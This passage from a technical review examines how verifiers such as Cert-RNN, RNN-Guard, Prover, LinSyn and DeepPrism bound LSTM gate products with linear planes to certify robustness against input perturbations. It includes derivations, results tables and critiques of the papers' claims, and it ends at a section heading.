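A = (σ(u_x) − σ(l_x)) (tanh(u_y) + tanh(l_y)) / (2 (u_x − l_x))
B = (σ(u_x) + σ(l_x)) (tanh(u_y) − tanh(l_y)) / (2 (u_y − l_y))
```

The lower plane passes through the corners (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y). For the upper plane, Du and colleagues use the point where a plane with these slopes is tangent to the surface. They call the surface concave, meaning dome-shaped.

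However, the surface is not a dome near the axes, so the printed rule is unsound. With x and y in [0, 1], the tangent point is at about (0.14, 0.37), and the plane through it is 0.022 below the surface at (1, 0.69). Raising the plane by 0.022 makes it a valid bound and leaves a gap of 0.114, still narrower than the coarse method's 0.141. If Cert-RNN's code follows the printed rule, some of its reported radii may be too large.

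### Radii and running times

Du and colleagues compared both versions with POPQORN on handwritten digits. They label their networks by "layers" and hidden units, but their own arithmetic for a network labelled 2 splits a 784-pixel image into two frames, so the first number counts frames. These are their results for LSTMs with 32 units, as average certified radii and average running times:

| Network | POPQORN radius | Coarse Cert-RNN radius | Cert-RNN radius | POPQORN minutes | Coarse Cert-RNN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
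|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-1-32 | 0.0152 | 0.0132 | 0.0187 | 46.78 | 0.90 | 2.66 |
| LSTM-2-32 | 0.0147 | 0.0132 | 0.0176 | 150.00 | 2.47 | 8.42 |
| LSTM-4-32 | 0.0093 | 0.0071 | 0.0095 | 551.70 | 7.61 | 29.24 |
| LSTM-7-32 | 0.0054 | 0.0031 | 0.0056 | 1,522.77 | 20.82 | 90.99 |

Cert-RNN is between 17 and 19 times faster than POPQORN on all four networks. The paper reports a factor of 23 for LSTM-1-32, but the times it lists give 17.6. On film reviews, POPQORN needed more than 24 hours to certify an LSTM for a single word, so Du and colleagues left it out of the LSTM comparisons on text.

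Gate products slow POPQORN down, but it can also be slow without them. On plain recurrent networks, which have no gate products, POPQORN took 1,342 minutes on film reviews averaging about 23 words, while Cert-RNN took 40. POPQORN was faster on plain networks for digits with four frames, taking 0.30 minutes against Cert-RNN's 1.72.

The gain in radius is much smaller. It is 23% with one frame and 20% with two, but only 2% with four and 4% with seven. At seven frames the difference is 0.0002, while the standard deviation of the radii across images is about 0.0016. Du and colleagues also report that the two methods certify roughly the same share of images for the four-frame LSTMs, so Cert-RNN's main advantage on longer sequences was speed.

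The quality of the planes seems to matter more than the choice between zonotopes and POPQORN's linear bounds. Du and colleagues attribute the larger radii to zonotopes, which keep track of shared dependence. But the coarse version also uses zonotopes, and its radius is smaller than POPQORN's on every LSTM they tested, by 43% at seven frames.

The gain may also shrink because Cert-RNN has to keep its lower and upper planes parallel, while POPQORN can tilt them separately. The effect of this restriction could build up over several steps. In plain recurrent networks, where the verifier only has to bound tanh, Cert-RNN's radius was still 42% larger than POPQORN's at fourteen frames with 32 units. This comparison is only suggestive, since the networks differ in other ways.

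All these radii are for an attacker who changes one frame at a time. A frame is the whole image for LSTM-1-32 and a seventh of the image for LSTM-7-32, yet the certified radius falls by 70% from the first to the second. A weaker attacker should make certification easier, so much of the fall probably comes from looser bounds.

Du and colleagues also tried changing all frames together, but only on plain recurrent networks. With fourteen frames and 32 units, the average radius dropped from 0.0270 to 0.0127. They ran no comparison because, they write, POPQORN "cannot handle this threat model". This is incorrect, since Ko and colleagues let every frame change in their main derivation and first experiment.

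### RNN-Guard: a zonotope and a box together

In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) focus on an attacker who changes all frames. Many attacks on text do this, changing more and more words until the prediction flips. Zhang and colleagues call their method the first certified defence against such attacks, but POPQORN had certified LSTMs under the same threat model four years earlier. They also repeat the claim that POPQORN propagates intervals.

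Allowing every frame to change makes the bounds less precise, because each step receives new uncertainty from its own input, which widens the ranges that the planes must cover. Zhang and colleagues use tanh over [0, 1] and over [0, 2] as an example. The gap between Cert-RNN's parallel lines grows from 0.08 on the first range to 0.28 on the second.

Zhang and colleagues use an abstract domain called InterZono to address a side effect of Cert-RNN's construction. Cert-RNN minimises the gap between two parallel lines, but this does not minimise the range of outputs they allow. Over [−4, 0], its lines allow outputs down to −1.54, although tanh never goes below −1. Du and colleagues had acknowledged this kind of problem, noting that the best approximation would have the smallest output range.

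An InterZono is the intersection of two zonotopes. The *main domain* uses Cert-RNN's parallel planes and keeps track of shared dependence. The *support domain* encloses each nonlinear result in a box, which ignores the dependence but often has better limits. One nonlinear step works like this:

1. Compute each input's interval in both domains. Keep the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits.
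2. Fit the parallel lines or planes over these narrower intervals, and update the main domain with them.
3. Start a new support domain, a box running from the smallest to the largest value of the function over the same intervals.

Affine steps transform both zonotopes. In the tanh example, the main domain gives [−1.54, 0] and the box gives [−0.9993, 0], so the verifier keeps the narrower interval. The next planes then have to cover a smaller area.

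Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of reviews, Rotten Tomatoes for films and Yelp for businesses, with every word's numerical representation open to change. The baseline was their own verifier with ordinary zonotopes. They do not give the radius alongside these certified accuracies:

| Network | Rotten Tomatoes, zonotope | Rotten Tomatoes, InterZono | Yelp, zonotope | Yelp, InterZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|
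| LSTM, 32 units | 6.80% | 14.81% | 15.67% | 27.37% |
| LSTM, 64 units | 5.79% | 10.58% | 14.32% | 22.60% |
| GRU, 32 units | 17.38% | 17.83% | 21.69% | 22.07% |
| GRU, 64 units | 17.14% | 18.18% | 28.81% | 29.44% |

The largest gain, "up to 2.18 times", is in the first row for Rotten Tomatoes. The other LSTMs improve by factors of 1.6 to 1.8, and the GRUs by about one percentage point at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LSTMs benefit more because they contain more nonlinear functions. The running time hardly changed on Rotten Tomatoes and rose by 12% to 21% on Yelp.

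### Training a network to pass the verifier

The networks in that table were probably trained with RNN-Guard itself. On Yelp, their accuracies on unchanged reviews match, to the second decimal, those of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained this way. At each update in this method, called certified training, the verifier encloses the outputs for the perturbed input, finds the largest loss anywhere in the enclosure, and combines it with the usual training loss. The network thus learns weights that keep the enclosure on the correct side of the decision boundary.

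The effect on certified accuracy is dramatic. For LSTMs with 32 units on Rotten Tomatoes, at a radius of 0.03, the results were:

| Training method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged reviews | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.41% | 75.24% | 9.4 |
| On examples from a strong attack (PGD) | 0.65% | 75.95% | 152.7 |
| With POPQORN's bounds | 0.97% | 74.77% | 460.8 |
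| With Cert-RNN | 0.69% | 74.61% | 14,392.9 |
| With RNN-Guard | 65.29% | 73.94% | 3,486.6 |

Ordinary accuracy falls by 1.3 percentage points here. On Yelp it falls further, from 79.83% to 72.39%, and a single pass through the training data takes nearly 13 hours instead of just over two minutes.

The gap between 65% and less than 1% exaggerates the difference in actual robustness, because only the RNN-Guard network was trained to suit this verifier under this threat model. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD, the RNN-Guard network still did better, but by much less. It classified 67.61% of the reviews correctly, compared with 44.70% for the ordinary LSTM.

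In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a stronger attack, which tries many combinations of attack methods, and accuracy fell below the certified figure for all eight RNN-Guard networks they tested. This problem is more serious, because certified accuracy is a lower limit on the share of inputs that are robust, and no attack within the same radius should push accuracy below it. For the LSTM in the table, accuracy under this attack was 56.80%, compared with a certified 65.29%. For a plain recurrent network with 32 units that detects toxic comments, it was 36.56%, compared with a certified 76.41%.

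The two figures cannot both be right for the same network, test inputs and radius. Either the stronger attack ran under different conditions from those described, or some of the certificates are unsound. RNN-Guard uses Cert-RNN's planes for σ(x) times tanh(y), including the faulty first case, but this fault cannot fully explain the contradiction, which also appears in the plain recurrent networks, where there are no gate products.

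## One lower and one upper plane by linear programming

Cert-RNN's formulas are fast, but its two planes have to be parallel. Prover, Ryou and colleagues' verifier, chooses the slope of each plane separately and needs no gradient search. It fits a plane to sampled points by linear programming, computes how far the plane crosses the surface, and shifts it back by that amount. Prover can also learn mixtures of several planes, but its basic version uses one lower and one upper plane for each gate product. The verifier was called R2 in an earlier version of the paper, *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020).

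### The ideal plane

Let h(x, y) be the gate product and R the rectangle of possible x and y. Ryou and colleagues define the best lower plane as the one that leaves the least volume between itself and the surface:

```
minimise     ∬_R [ h(x, y) − (A x + B y + C) ] dx dy
subject to   A x + B y + C  ≤  h(x, y)        for every (x, y) in R
```

The upper plane is found by solving the same problem, except that the plane must lie above the function instead of below it. Volume is a proxy for the margin bound, which decides certification and depends on the whole network.

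The volume under the surface is fixed, and the volume under a plane is the area of the rectangle R times the plane's height at the centre of R. The best lower plane is therefore the sound plane that is highest at the centre.

The constraint is the hard part, because it covers infinitely many points and h contains exponentials. Ryou and colleagues say that the optimal planes have no closed form, in contrast to those for a plain product xy. For that product, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, quote planes that are known to be optimal by volume:

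```
l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y   ≤   xy   ≤   u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y
```

The lower plane is sound because (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is never negative, and the upper plane is sound because (x − l_x)(u_y − y) is never negative either. This short argument does not work for gate products in general because they involve the sigmoid and tanh.

### Fitting the plane to sampled points

Prover draws n points at random from the rectangle and enforces the constraint only there. In their experiments, Ryou and colleagues use 100 points.

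```
minimise     Σ_i [ h(x_i, y_i) − (A x_i + B y_i + C) ]
subject to   A x_i + B y_i + C  ≤  h(x_i, y_i)        for i = 1, ..., n
```

Each h(x_i, y_i) is now a number, so the objective and the constraints are linear in the unknowns A, B and C. A standard solver can therefore solve this linear program to optimality in polynomial time. Ryou and colleagues contrast this with POPQORN's gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to converge to the best plane.

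The fitted plane is usually unsound. It typically touches the surface at three of the sampled points, and the surface can dip below it wherever no point was sampled. The corners are especially risky because a random sample almost never includes them. Sampling more points makes the violation smaller but does not remove it.

To repair the plane, Prover computes the smallest value of the gap between surface and plane, and adds it to the constant:

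```
F(x, y)  =  h(x, y) − (A x + B y + C)
Δ        =  the minimum of F over R
C        ←  C + Δ
```

If the lower plane is above the surface somewhere, Δ is negative and the plane moves down until it just touches the surface. For an upper plane, Prover adds the maximum of F instead. Soundness depends only on computing Δ correctly, so a poor sample makes the plane loose but not unsound.

### Where the worst violation can be

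Fermat's theorem on stationary points says that a smooth function can reach a minimum or maximum inside a region only where its partial derivatives are zero. The minimum of F must therefore be at a corner, at a stationary point along an edge, or at a stationary point in the interior. For σ(x) tanh(y), the conditions are:

```
edge with x fixed:     1 − tanh²(y)  =  B / σ(x)
edge with y fixed:     σ(x) (1 − σ(x))  =  A / tanh(y)
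interior:              both equations at once
```

Each edge equation is a quadratic, in tanh(y) or in σ(x), so it has at most two solutions. For the interior, write s for σ(x). The second equation gives tanh(y) = A/(s(1 − s)), and substituting this into the first eliminates y:

```
s⁴ − (2 + B) s³ + (1 + 2B) s² − B s − A²  =  0
```

Each root s between 0 and 1 gives a point with x = ln(s/(1 − s)) and the tanh(y) above, and Prover keeps the point if it lies in the rectangle. At most two roots can qualify, because the equation is equivalent to s(1 − s)²(s − B) = A², and where the left side is positive between 0 and 1, it rises once and then falls once. Prover evaluates F at no more than 14 points, including the corners. Some of these points may be saddles, but including them doesn't change the minimum, because Prover takes the lowest value of F.

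F can have an interior minimum that affects a lower plane only where x is positive and y is negative, because the surface is bowl-shaped only there. For an upper plane, the interior matters only where x and y are both positive, because the surface is dome-shaped there if y is large enough.

The other gate product, σ(x) times y, is easier. Its second derivatives are σ''(x)y in the x direction, 0 in the y direction and σ'(x) for the mixed term. The determinant of this matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is

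```
σ''(x) y · 0 − σ'(x)²  =  −σ'(x)²  <  0
```

A negative determinant means that the surface curves up in one direction and down in another. Subtracting a plane does not change this, so every interior stationary point is a saddle and the minimum is on the boundary. On the edges where x is fixed, F is linear in y, so its minimum is at a corner. The only candidates for the minimum are therefore the four corners and at most two points on each edge where y is fixed.

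A computer finds the roots only approximately, so Δ is exact only up to rounding. The effect is small. F is flat at a stationary point, so an error of e in the point's location changes F by an amount proportional to e².

### One rectangle worked through

Take σ(x) tanh(y) again with x and y both in [0, 1], and suppose the sample contains only four points:

| x | y | Height of the surface |
|---|---|---|
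| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1036 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2071 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4115 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4582 |

The linear program returns the plane 0.0771x + 0.4178y + 0.0124. It passes through the first three points and is 0.050 below the fourth. Its height at the centre of the square is 0.260. We showed earlier from the corner heights that no sound lower plane can be higher than 0.190 there, so this one must cross the surface.

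Now check the candidates for the worst violation:

- At (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the plane is above the surface by 0.012, 0.0895 and 0.049. At (1, 1) it is 0.050 below.
- On the edge x = 0, the stationary point is at y = 0.43, where the plane is 0.011 below the surface. On the edge x = 1, it is at y = 0.78, where the plane is 0.062 below.
- On the edge y = 1, the equation gives x = ±2.05, outside the square. On the edge y = 0, the surface is flat, so F is a straight line and its minimum is at a corner.
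- The quartic's two usable roots correspond to x = −0.15 and x = 1.98, also outside.

The worst violation is 0.0895, at (1, 0). Lowering the plane by that amount gives

```
0.0771 x + 0.4178 y − 0.0771  ≤  σ(x) tanh(y)
```

The shifted plane is sound, but its height at the centre is 0.170 instead of the ideal 0.190. The volume between the plane and the surface is 0.099, about a quarter more than the minimum of 0.079. The extra volume comes from the plane's slopes, which the shift does not change.

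The four corners of this square would have been a better sample than any random one. When x and y are both non-negative, F is concave along every line parallel to an axis, so a lower plane that is sound at the corners is sound everywhere in the square. The linear program on just those four points then returns an ideal plane, which does have a closed form here.

Upper planes need the other checks. Cert-RNN's printed upper plane for this square has B = 0.469, and with x = 1 the edge equation gives tanh(y) = 0.60, or y = 0.69. At that point the plane is 0.022 below the surface. Prover's shift would have corrected the error automatically.

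### What the optimality theorem promises

The method of sampling, fitting and shifting comes from a verifier for rotated and translated images. Balunović, Baader and colleagues used it in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) to bound each pixel's brightness by linear functions of parameters such as the rotation angle φ. In their small example, fitting to five sampled angles gives the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ. They then search for the largest violation by repeatedly splitting the range of angles and bounding the violation on each part, until they know the maximum to within 0.02. The search returns 0.08, so they lower the line by 0.08 + 0.02, to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

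They proved that the method is asymptotically optimal. Let L be the average gap between the surface and the final, shifted plane, L* the smallest average gap that any sound plane can achieve, and ε the tolerance of the search (here not a perturbation radius). Then for every δ > 0 there is a number N_δ such that, with high probability,

```
| L − L* |  <  δ + ε        whenever the number of samples exceeds N_δ
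```

As the sampled points fill the region, the sample average approaches the true average, and a plane that satisfies the constraint at those points comes closer to satisfying it everywhere. Ryou and colleagues extend the guarantee to gate products. They solve for the stationary points directly, so they don't need a search tolerance.

The theorem gives no value for N_δ, so it does not establish that 100 points are enough. Some evidence comes from an experiment by Balunović and colleagues with images rotated by up to 2 degrees and scaled by up to 5%:

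| Samples | Search tolerance | Seconds | Images certified | Average distance between lower and upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 54.8% | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 96.5% | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 4.9 | 97.8% | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 46.1 | 98.2% | 0.005 |

The first two rows use the same number of samples, so the increase from 54.8% to 96.5% comes entirely from a more accurate shift. Going from 100 samples to 10,000, with a finer tolerance, adds less than two percentage points. This supports Prover's approach of using few samples and an exact shift. The evidence is indirect, though, because the method bounds each pixel only once, before the image enters the network, whereas in an LSTM a slightly loose plane widens the rectangles for all later planes.

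The theorem also concerns only the volume at one gate product, and planes with the same volume can have different slopes. For example, the two lower planes compared earlier for the unit square are both ideal, since each is sound and has height 0.190 at the centre. The positions of the random points determine which one the linear program comes close to.

The same tie occurs in Ryou and colleagues' own example. Their lower plane for h₂ is 0.04o₂ + 0.46c₂ + 0.01, and when they sample from part of the rectangle they also obtain 0.13o₂ + 0.63c₂ − 0.17. At the centre of the range that the variables actually cover, the two planes have heights of about 0.28 and 0.275, which are equal to within the rounding of the printed coefficients. Ryou and colleagues describe their planes in this example as optimal, which is true by volume, but the planes fail to certify a robust input. Choosing the optimal plane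 at every gate product therefore does not guarantee an optimal margin bound.

### Speed and precision against POPQORN

Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on the ten digits and the seven-frame LSTM described earlier. A full pass through this network has 672 gate products and needs 1,344 planes, two for each product. The search for the certified radius must compute new planes at every trial radius.

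The single-plane version of Prover took 65 seconds per image on average, the version that mixes planes took 348, and POPQORN took 2,160, about 33 times as long as the single-plane version. The single-plane version also certified larger radii than POPQORN, so it was more precise as well as faster, whereas the coarse version of Cert-RNN gave up precision to gain speed.

The speed difference is too large to be due to chance, even with only ten images. It is less clear how much of the gain in radius comes from better planes, because Prover bounds the margin directly, whereas POPQORN bounds the scores separately. POPQORN would probably have certified somewhat larger radii if it had kept its own planes but used Prover's final test.

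### LinSyn: the same fit, with a solver to check it

Prover's shift relies on derivatives worked out by hand for two particular functions. A network with a different activation would need a new derivation. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, automate this step, so that a user supplies only the definition of the function. For an upper plane, their method works as follows:

1. Take evenly spaced points in the rectangle and solve a linear program. The constraints apply at the sampled points, as in Prover, but the objective is the exact volume under the plane instead of a sum over the sample.
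2. Estimate the worst violation with L-BFGS-B, a standard local optimiser that follows the function's derivatives. It can get stuck at a point that is only locally the worst, so the estimate is not yet a proof.
3. Raise the plane by the estimate plus about 0.000001.
4. Ask dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, to prove that no point of the surface is above the plane. dReal splits the rectangle into smaller and smaller boxes and checks each with interval arithmetic. If the proof fails, raise the plane by another 0.000001 and try again.

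The extra slack is negligible compared with gaps like the 0.097 found in the unit square. The drawback is running time, although computing a pair of planes typically takes less than a hundredth of a second.

Paulsen and Wang illustrate the first step with the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], sampled at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75, but the upper line they print, 0.104x + 0.649, is incorrect. At x = 1.5 it equals 0.805, below the sigmoid's 0.818, which violates one of the constraints they list. Solving their linear program gives 0.204x + 0.511. The error does not affect the method's soundness, which depends on the last step.

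They tested LSTMs with 64 hidden units on sentences from film reviews, taking 100 sentences and discarding the misclassified ones. The attacker could change each number representing the first word by up to 0.04. One comparison was with AutoLiRPA, a general tool that breaks a gate product into simpler operations, bounds each one, and combines the bounds. Times are totals for the test set:

| LSTM activations | AutoLiRPA certified | LinSyn certified | AutoLiRPA seconds | LinSyn seconds |
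|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 | 1,074 |
| Log-log | 16% | 82% | 1,072 | 2,859 |
| Hard tanh | not supported | 64% | – | 2,300 |

On the standard LSTM, the simpler tool certified slightly more and was 29 times faster. Paulsen and Wang suggest that splitting a gate product loses little precision because x and y are separate variables. Splitting loses more for a function such as x times σ(x), because it ignores that both factors depend on the same x.

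This cannot be the whole explanation, because x and y are also separate in the log-log LSTM, where AutoLiRPA reached only 16%. The log-log function is an S-shaped curve built from nested exponentials. AutoLiRPA has ready-made bounds for sigmoid and tanh, but it must build the log-log bounds from those of several operations, each of which adds error. LinSyn's advantage there probably comes more from bounding the activation as a whole than from doing so for the product.

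On the standard LSTM, both tools certified over 90% of the sentences when only one word was perturbed by a small amount. That left little room for a difference, so the result doesn't show that joint planes are pointless. Cert-RNN's operation-by-operation method left a wider gap in the unit square than a single joint step, and such differences matter more when the intervals are wide and every frame can change.

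Paulsen and Wang also ran POPQORN on the standard LSTM. It certified 93% in 1,517 seconds, while LinSyn certified 90% in 1,074 seconds. The other comparison lists 91% for LinSyn, with the same running time. In their introduction, they describe LinSyn's accuracy as "equal to or better than" POPQORN's, which these figures do not support. But with at most 100 sentences, a gap of three percentage points is about three sentences, so the two are best treated as equally accurate.

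This weakens the idea that planes from a sampled linear program are much tighter than POPQORN's on narrow ranges, and it fits the suspicion that Prover's larger radii came partly from its final test. The speed-up is also only 1.4-fold, compared with 33-fold for Prover. The machines and test set-ups differed, but LinSyn also spends time on calls to dReal, which Prover avoids by solving a few equations.

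### STR-Cert: the planes in text recognition

Shao and colleagues reused Prover's planes to certify systems that read text in photographs, such as shop signs and number plates. Two of their three recognisers contain LSTMs. In these two, convolutional layers turn the image into a sequence of features, an LSTM processes the sequence, and a decoder chooses the characters. One uses a CTC decoder, which merges repeated labels and removes blanks, and the other uses an attention decoder, which contains a second LSTM. The third recogniser, a Vision Transformer, cuts the image into patches and predicts all the characters in parallel.

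These networks have 500,000 to 700,000 parameters. Shao and colleagues tested the first 200 correctly read images in each of six collections, letting the attacker change every pixel. Averaged over the six, the percentages certified were:

| Recogniser | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC decoder, one LSTM | 96.8% | 72.7% | 39.5% | 49 |
| Attention decoder, two LSTMs | 90.7% | 59.8% | 29.3% | 92 |
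| Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 71.2% | 55.4% | 14 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the steeper fall in the two LSTM recognisers' results to the gate products and the loss of precision from step to step. The three networks were trained differently, so some of the gap may come from real differences in robustness. At the middle radius, the recogniser with one LSTM did slightly better than the Transformer.

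The CTC recogniser's frame-by-frame results give more direct evidence. For each frame, the verifier lists the labels it cannot rule out, and this list grew from one frame to the next, usually sharply, as one would expect if the planes become looser along the sequence. Certification rates for both LSTM recognisers also dropped markedly for text longer than nine characters, and the attention decoder had trouble from eleven onwards. Large text recognisers usually stack several bidirectional LSTM layers, and Shao and colleagues consider these extremely difficult, perhaps infeasible, to certify with current methods.

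## Choosing the planes by volume and surface area

Prover ranks planes by volume alone, although planes of equal volume can have different slopes and lead to different margin bounds. DeepPrism, which Lin and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI-26, works much like Prover but adds a second criterion based on surface area.

DeepPrism's two planes are just as independent as Prover's by its own formulas, although Lin and colleagues explain DeepPrism's advantage by saying that Prover solves for the two planes separately and "neglects the relationship between the bounding planes". DeepPrism's real novelty is the surface-area term, which has some strange consequences as printed.

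### The truncated prism

Take a lower plane L and an upper plane U over the rectangle of possible x and y. With four vertical walls along the rectangle's edges, they enclose a solid with sloping ends, which Lin and colleagues call a truncated rectangular prism. The surface of the gate product lies inside it. If the rectangle has widths w and v, the volume is

```
height  =  U(centre) − L(centre)
V       =  w v · height
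```

As with the volume under a single plane, only the height at the centre matters. Lin and colleagues prove the formula by cutting the solid into triangular prisms. Xiao, Bai and colleagues had already stated the underlying idea in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (2022), that a bound has the least volume if its height at the centre of the box is the best possible.

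For σ(x) tanh(y) with x and y in [0, 1], the best lower plane has height 0.190 at the centre, as shown earlier. The best upper plane is about 0.112x + 0.460y + 0.008, which has height 0.294 at the centre. The smallest possible prism is therefore 0.103 high at the centre, and its volume is also 0.103 because its base has area 1.

### The objective and its weight

Lin and colleagues start from a weighted sum of the volume V and the surface area S, αV + (1 − α)S, where α is between 0 and 1. The area of a sloping face involves a square root, so a linear program cannot minimise this sum directly. They therefore replace the area with the distances between each plane's corner heights and its centre height, and the volume with the height:

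```
sum  =  Σ |U(corner) − U(centre)|  +  Σ |L(corner) − L(centre)|      (4 corners each)

minimise   α · height + (1 − α) · sum
```

A linear program can handle the absolute values with a few extra variables. Using the height instead of the volume also makes the balance between the two terms independent of the rectangle's size, so one α can work for both narrow and wide ranges.

To choose α, they tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, computed the average margin bound for each, and kept the value with the highest average, 0.674. They do not report the dataset, network, inputs or perturbation radius they used for this search.

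If α was tuned on the test inputs, the reported accuracies would be too favourable to DeepPrism, though probably only slightly, because there is only one number to tune. Every certificate would still be sound, since α affects only which of the sound planes the verifier picks.

A weight above one half does not show that volume matters more, because the weights apply to quantities on different scales, one height and a sum of eight distances. Lin and colleagues nevertheless interpret the weight of 0.674 as a slight preference for volume.

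### Why the volume does not link the planes

According to Lin and colleagues, minimising the volume "naturally creates a synergistic relationship" between the two planes. To test this, write h for the gate product and split the volume at the surface:

```
∬ (U − L) dx dy   =   ∬ (U − h) dx dy   +   ∬ (h − L) dx dy
```

Ryou and colleagues minimise the first term on the right to find the ideal upper plane and the second to find the ideal lower plane, so the volume is exactly the sum of Prover's two ideal objectives.

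The constraints also separate, because U must stay above h, L must stay below h, and no constraint involves both. Changing the three coefficients of U therefore does not affect which lower planes are allowed or how much they contribute to the sum. Minimising the sum gives the same planes as minimising each part separately, apart from ties.

Adding the area term keeps the choices of U and L independent, because four of its distances depend only on U and the other four only on L. The full DeepPrism objective can therefore still be split into two separate problems, even if a solver receives them together. Cert-RNN's parallel planes are linked because they share a slope, and one that suits the lower plane may be bad for the upper one.

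Lin and colleagues say that solving one linear program instead of two should save time. But the single program has twice as many unknowns, and their measurements show no consistent saving. DeepPrism took 11% to 22% longer than Prover on images, about the same time on film reviews, and 3% to 17% less time on speech.

### What exact integration changes

Prover estimates the volume from random points, while DeepPrism computes it exactly. The difference is easier to see after rewriting Prover's objective. The surface heights at the sampled points are fixed numbers, so only the plane's heights there can change. For a plane, the average height at n points equals the height at the average of those points:

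```
(1/n) Σ L(x_i, y_i)   =   L(x̄, ȳ)
```

Prover therefore chooses the lower plane that is highest at the average of the sampled points, whereas exact integration uses the true centre. With the 100 random points that Ryou and colleagues use, the average typically misses the centre by about 3% of the width along each axis. Correcting this error should rarely change the volume much.

Sampling can still decide a tie. For example, the unit square has two ideal lower planes, 0.381y and 0.176x + 0.557y − 0.176, which differ by 0.176(x + y − 1). If the sampled points average to x + y below 1, Prover selects the first plane, and otherwise the second. This assumes that the sample also includes the corners, so that both planes satisfy the constraints exactly. With exact integration, the planes tie exactly, and volume alone cannot determine which to use.

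Exact integration also leaves the constraints unchanged. A linear program can enforce only finitely many constraints, so DeepPrism still has to pick points at which to compare each plane with the surface. Lin and colleagues describe Prover's sampling and refer to its algorithm for shifting an unsound plane, but they do not say how many points DeepPrism uses or whether those points include the corners.

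LinSyn had already used exact integration. Paulsen and Wang also tried minimising the volume between the plane and the function, and found almost identical results. This is expected because the volume under the function is fixed.

The same reasoning suggests that volume-only DeepPrism should perform much like Prover. Lin and colleagues point out that the average distance approaches the centre height as the number of sampled points grows. If DeepPrism's planes are much better than Prover's, the likely reasons are the area term and the choice of constraint points.

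### A penalty on slope

The corner sum has a simple form. Let a plane have slopes A and B, so that it rises by Aw across the rectangle in the x direction and by Bv in the y direction. Its corners then differ from its centre by (Aw + Bv)/2, (Aw − Bv)/2 and the negatives of these two numbers. Adding the four absolute values gives

```
|Aw + Bv| + |Aw − Bv|   =   2 max( |A| w, |B| v )
```

So the area term is a penalty on slope, equal to twice the larger of the plane's two rises, and is zero for a flat plane. For the two tied lower planes in the unit square, the penalties are 2 × 0.381 and 2 × 0.557, so 0.381y is the better choice.

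Gentle slopes help because they shrink the coefficients that backsubstitution passes to earlier neurons, so the gaps there loosen the final bounds less. But the slopes also describe how the product depends on the inputs, which allows terms to cancel, and a flat plane discards all of that information.

Volume alone is an imperfect guide. Xiao and colleagues compared two verifiers, VeriNet and DeepCert, on image networks with sigmoid activations. VeriNet's lines enclose the least area around each activation, while DeepCert's enclose more. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, the two certified nearly the same average radius, about 0.0359. On a six-layer network, VeriNet certified only 0.0302, while DeepCert certified 0.0360. Xiao and colleagues argue that bounds with the least area remain the tightest through one layer of propagation, but this does not show that they remain the tightest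 through a whole network. In some cases, they instead draw a line tangent to the activation at the value it receives from the unperturbed input.

The corner sum is only a rough substitute for surface area. The area of a sloping face is wv√(1 + A² + B²), which depends on both slopes, A and B, whereas the sum depends only on the larger rise. Over a unit square, a plane with slopes 1 and 0 has a corner sum of 2 and an area of 1.41. A plane with slopes 0.9 and 0.9 has a smaller corner sum of 1.8 but a larger area of 1.62.

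Lin and colleagues describe the area and the sum as positively correlated. Their proof shows that the area lies between two straight lines that both rise with the sum, so the area could still fall while the sum rises. They also mistakenly find different areas for the two halves of the sloping face when they cut it along a diagonal. The face is a parallelogram, so the halves must be equal.

The two penalties also differ on gentle slopes. For small A and B, the face's area grows with the squares of the slopes, so halving a slope cuts the extra area it adds by three quarters. The corner sum grows in direct proportion to the larger rise, so it penalizes slightly tilted planes relatively heavily.

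### Applying the objective to an affine function

Suppose the function to be bounded is itself a plane that rises by p > 0 across the rectangle in one direction and by q > 0 in the other. A good method should return that plane as both the lower and upper bound. Prover does so, because the plane has zero distance from the function at every sampled point.

For DeepPrism's objective, consider an upper plane with rises a and b, where a is at most p and b at most q. To be sound, it has to reach the function's highest corner, so at the centre it is above the function by half of each missing rise. Its contribution to the objective, leaving out a constant, is

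```
α · [ (p − a) + (q − b) ] / 2   +   2 (1 − α) · max(a, b)
```

Increasing both rises together from a flat plane lowers the first term by α per unit and raises the second by 2(1 − α), which is worthwhile only if α is above 2/3. Once one rise reaches the smaller of p and q, only the other can usefully increase. Each further unit lowers the first term by only α/2 but still raises the second by 2(1 − α), which is worthwhile only if α is above 0.8. The lower plane behaves in the same way.

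| Weight α | Rises of both planes | Height of the prism |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 0 and 0 | p + q |
| Between 2/3 and 0.8 | Both equal to the smaller of p and q | The difference between p and q |
| Above 0.8 | p and q | 0 |

The tuned value of 0.674 is in the middle range, just above the first threshold. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.3, the printed objective gives planes that rise by 0.1 in both directions and are 0.2 apart, even though a perfect plane is available.

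This matters for real gate products because any smooth surface is nearly flat over a small enough rectangle. Halving both widths cuts the gap to about a quarter for Prover's ideal planes, but only to about half for the planes that the printed objective selects at 0.674, unless the two rises are equal.

### The same thresholds for curved surfaces

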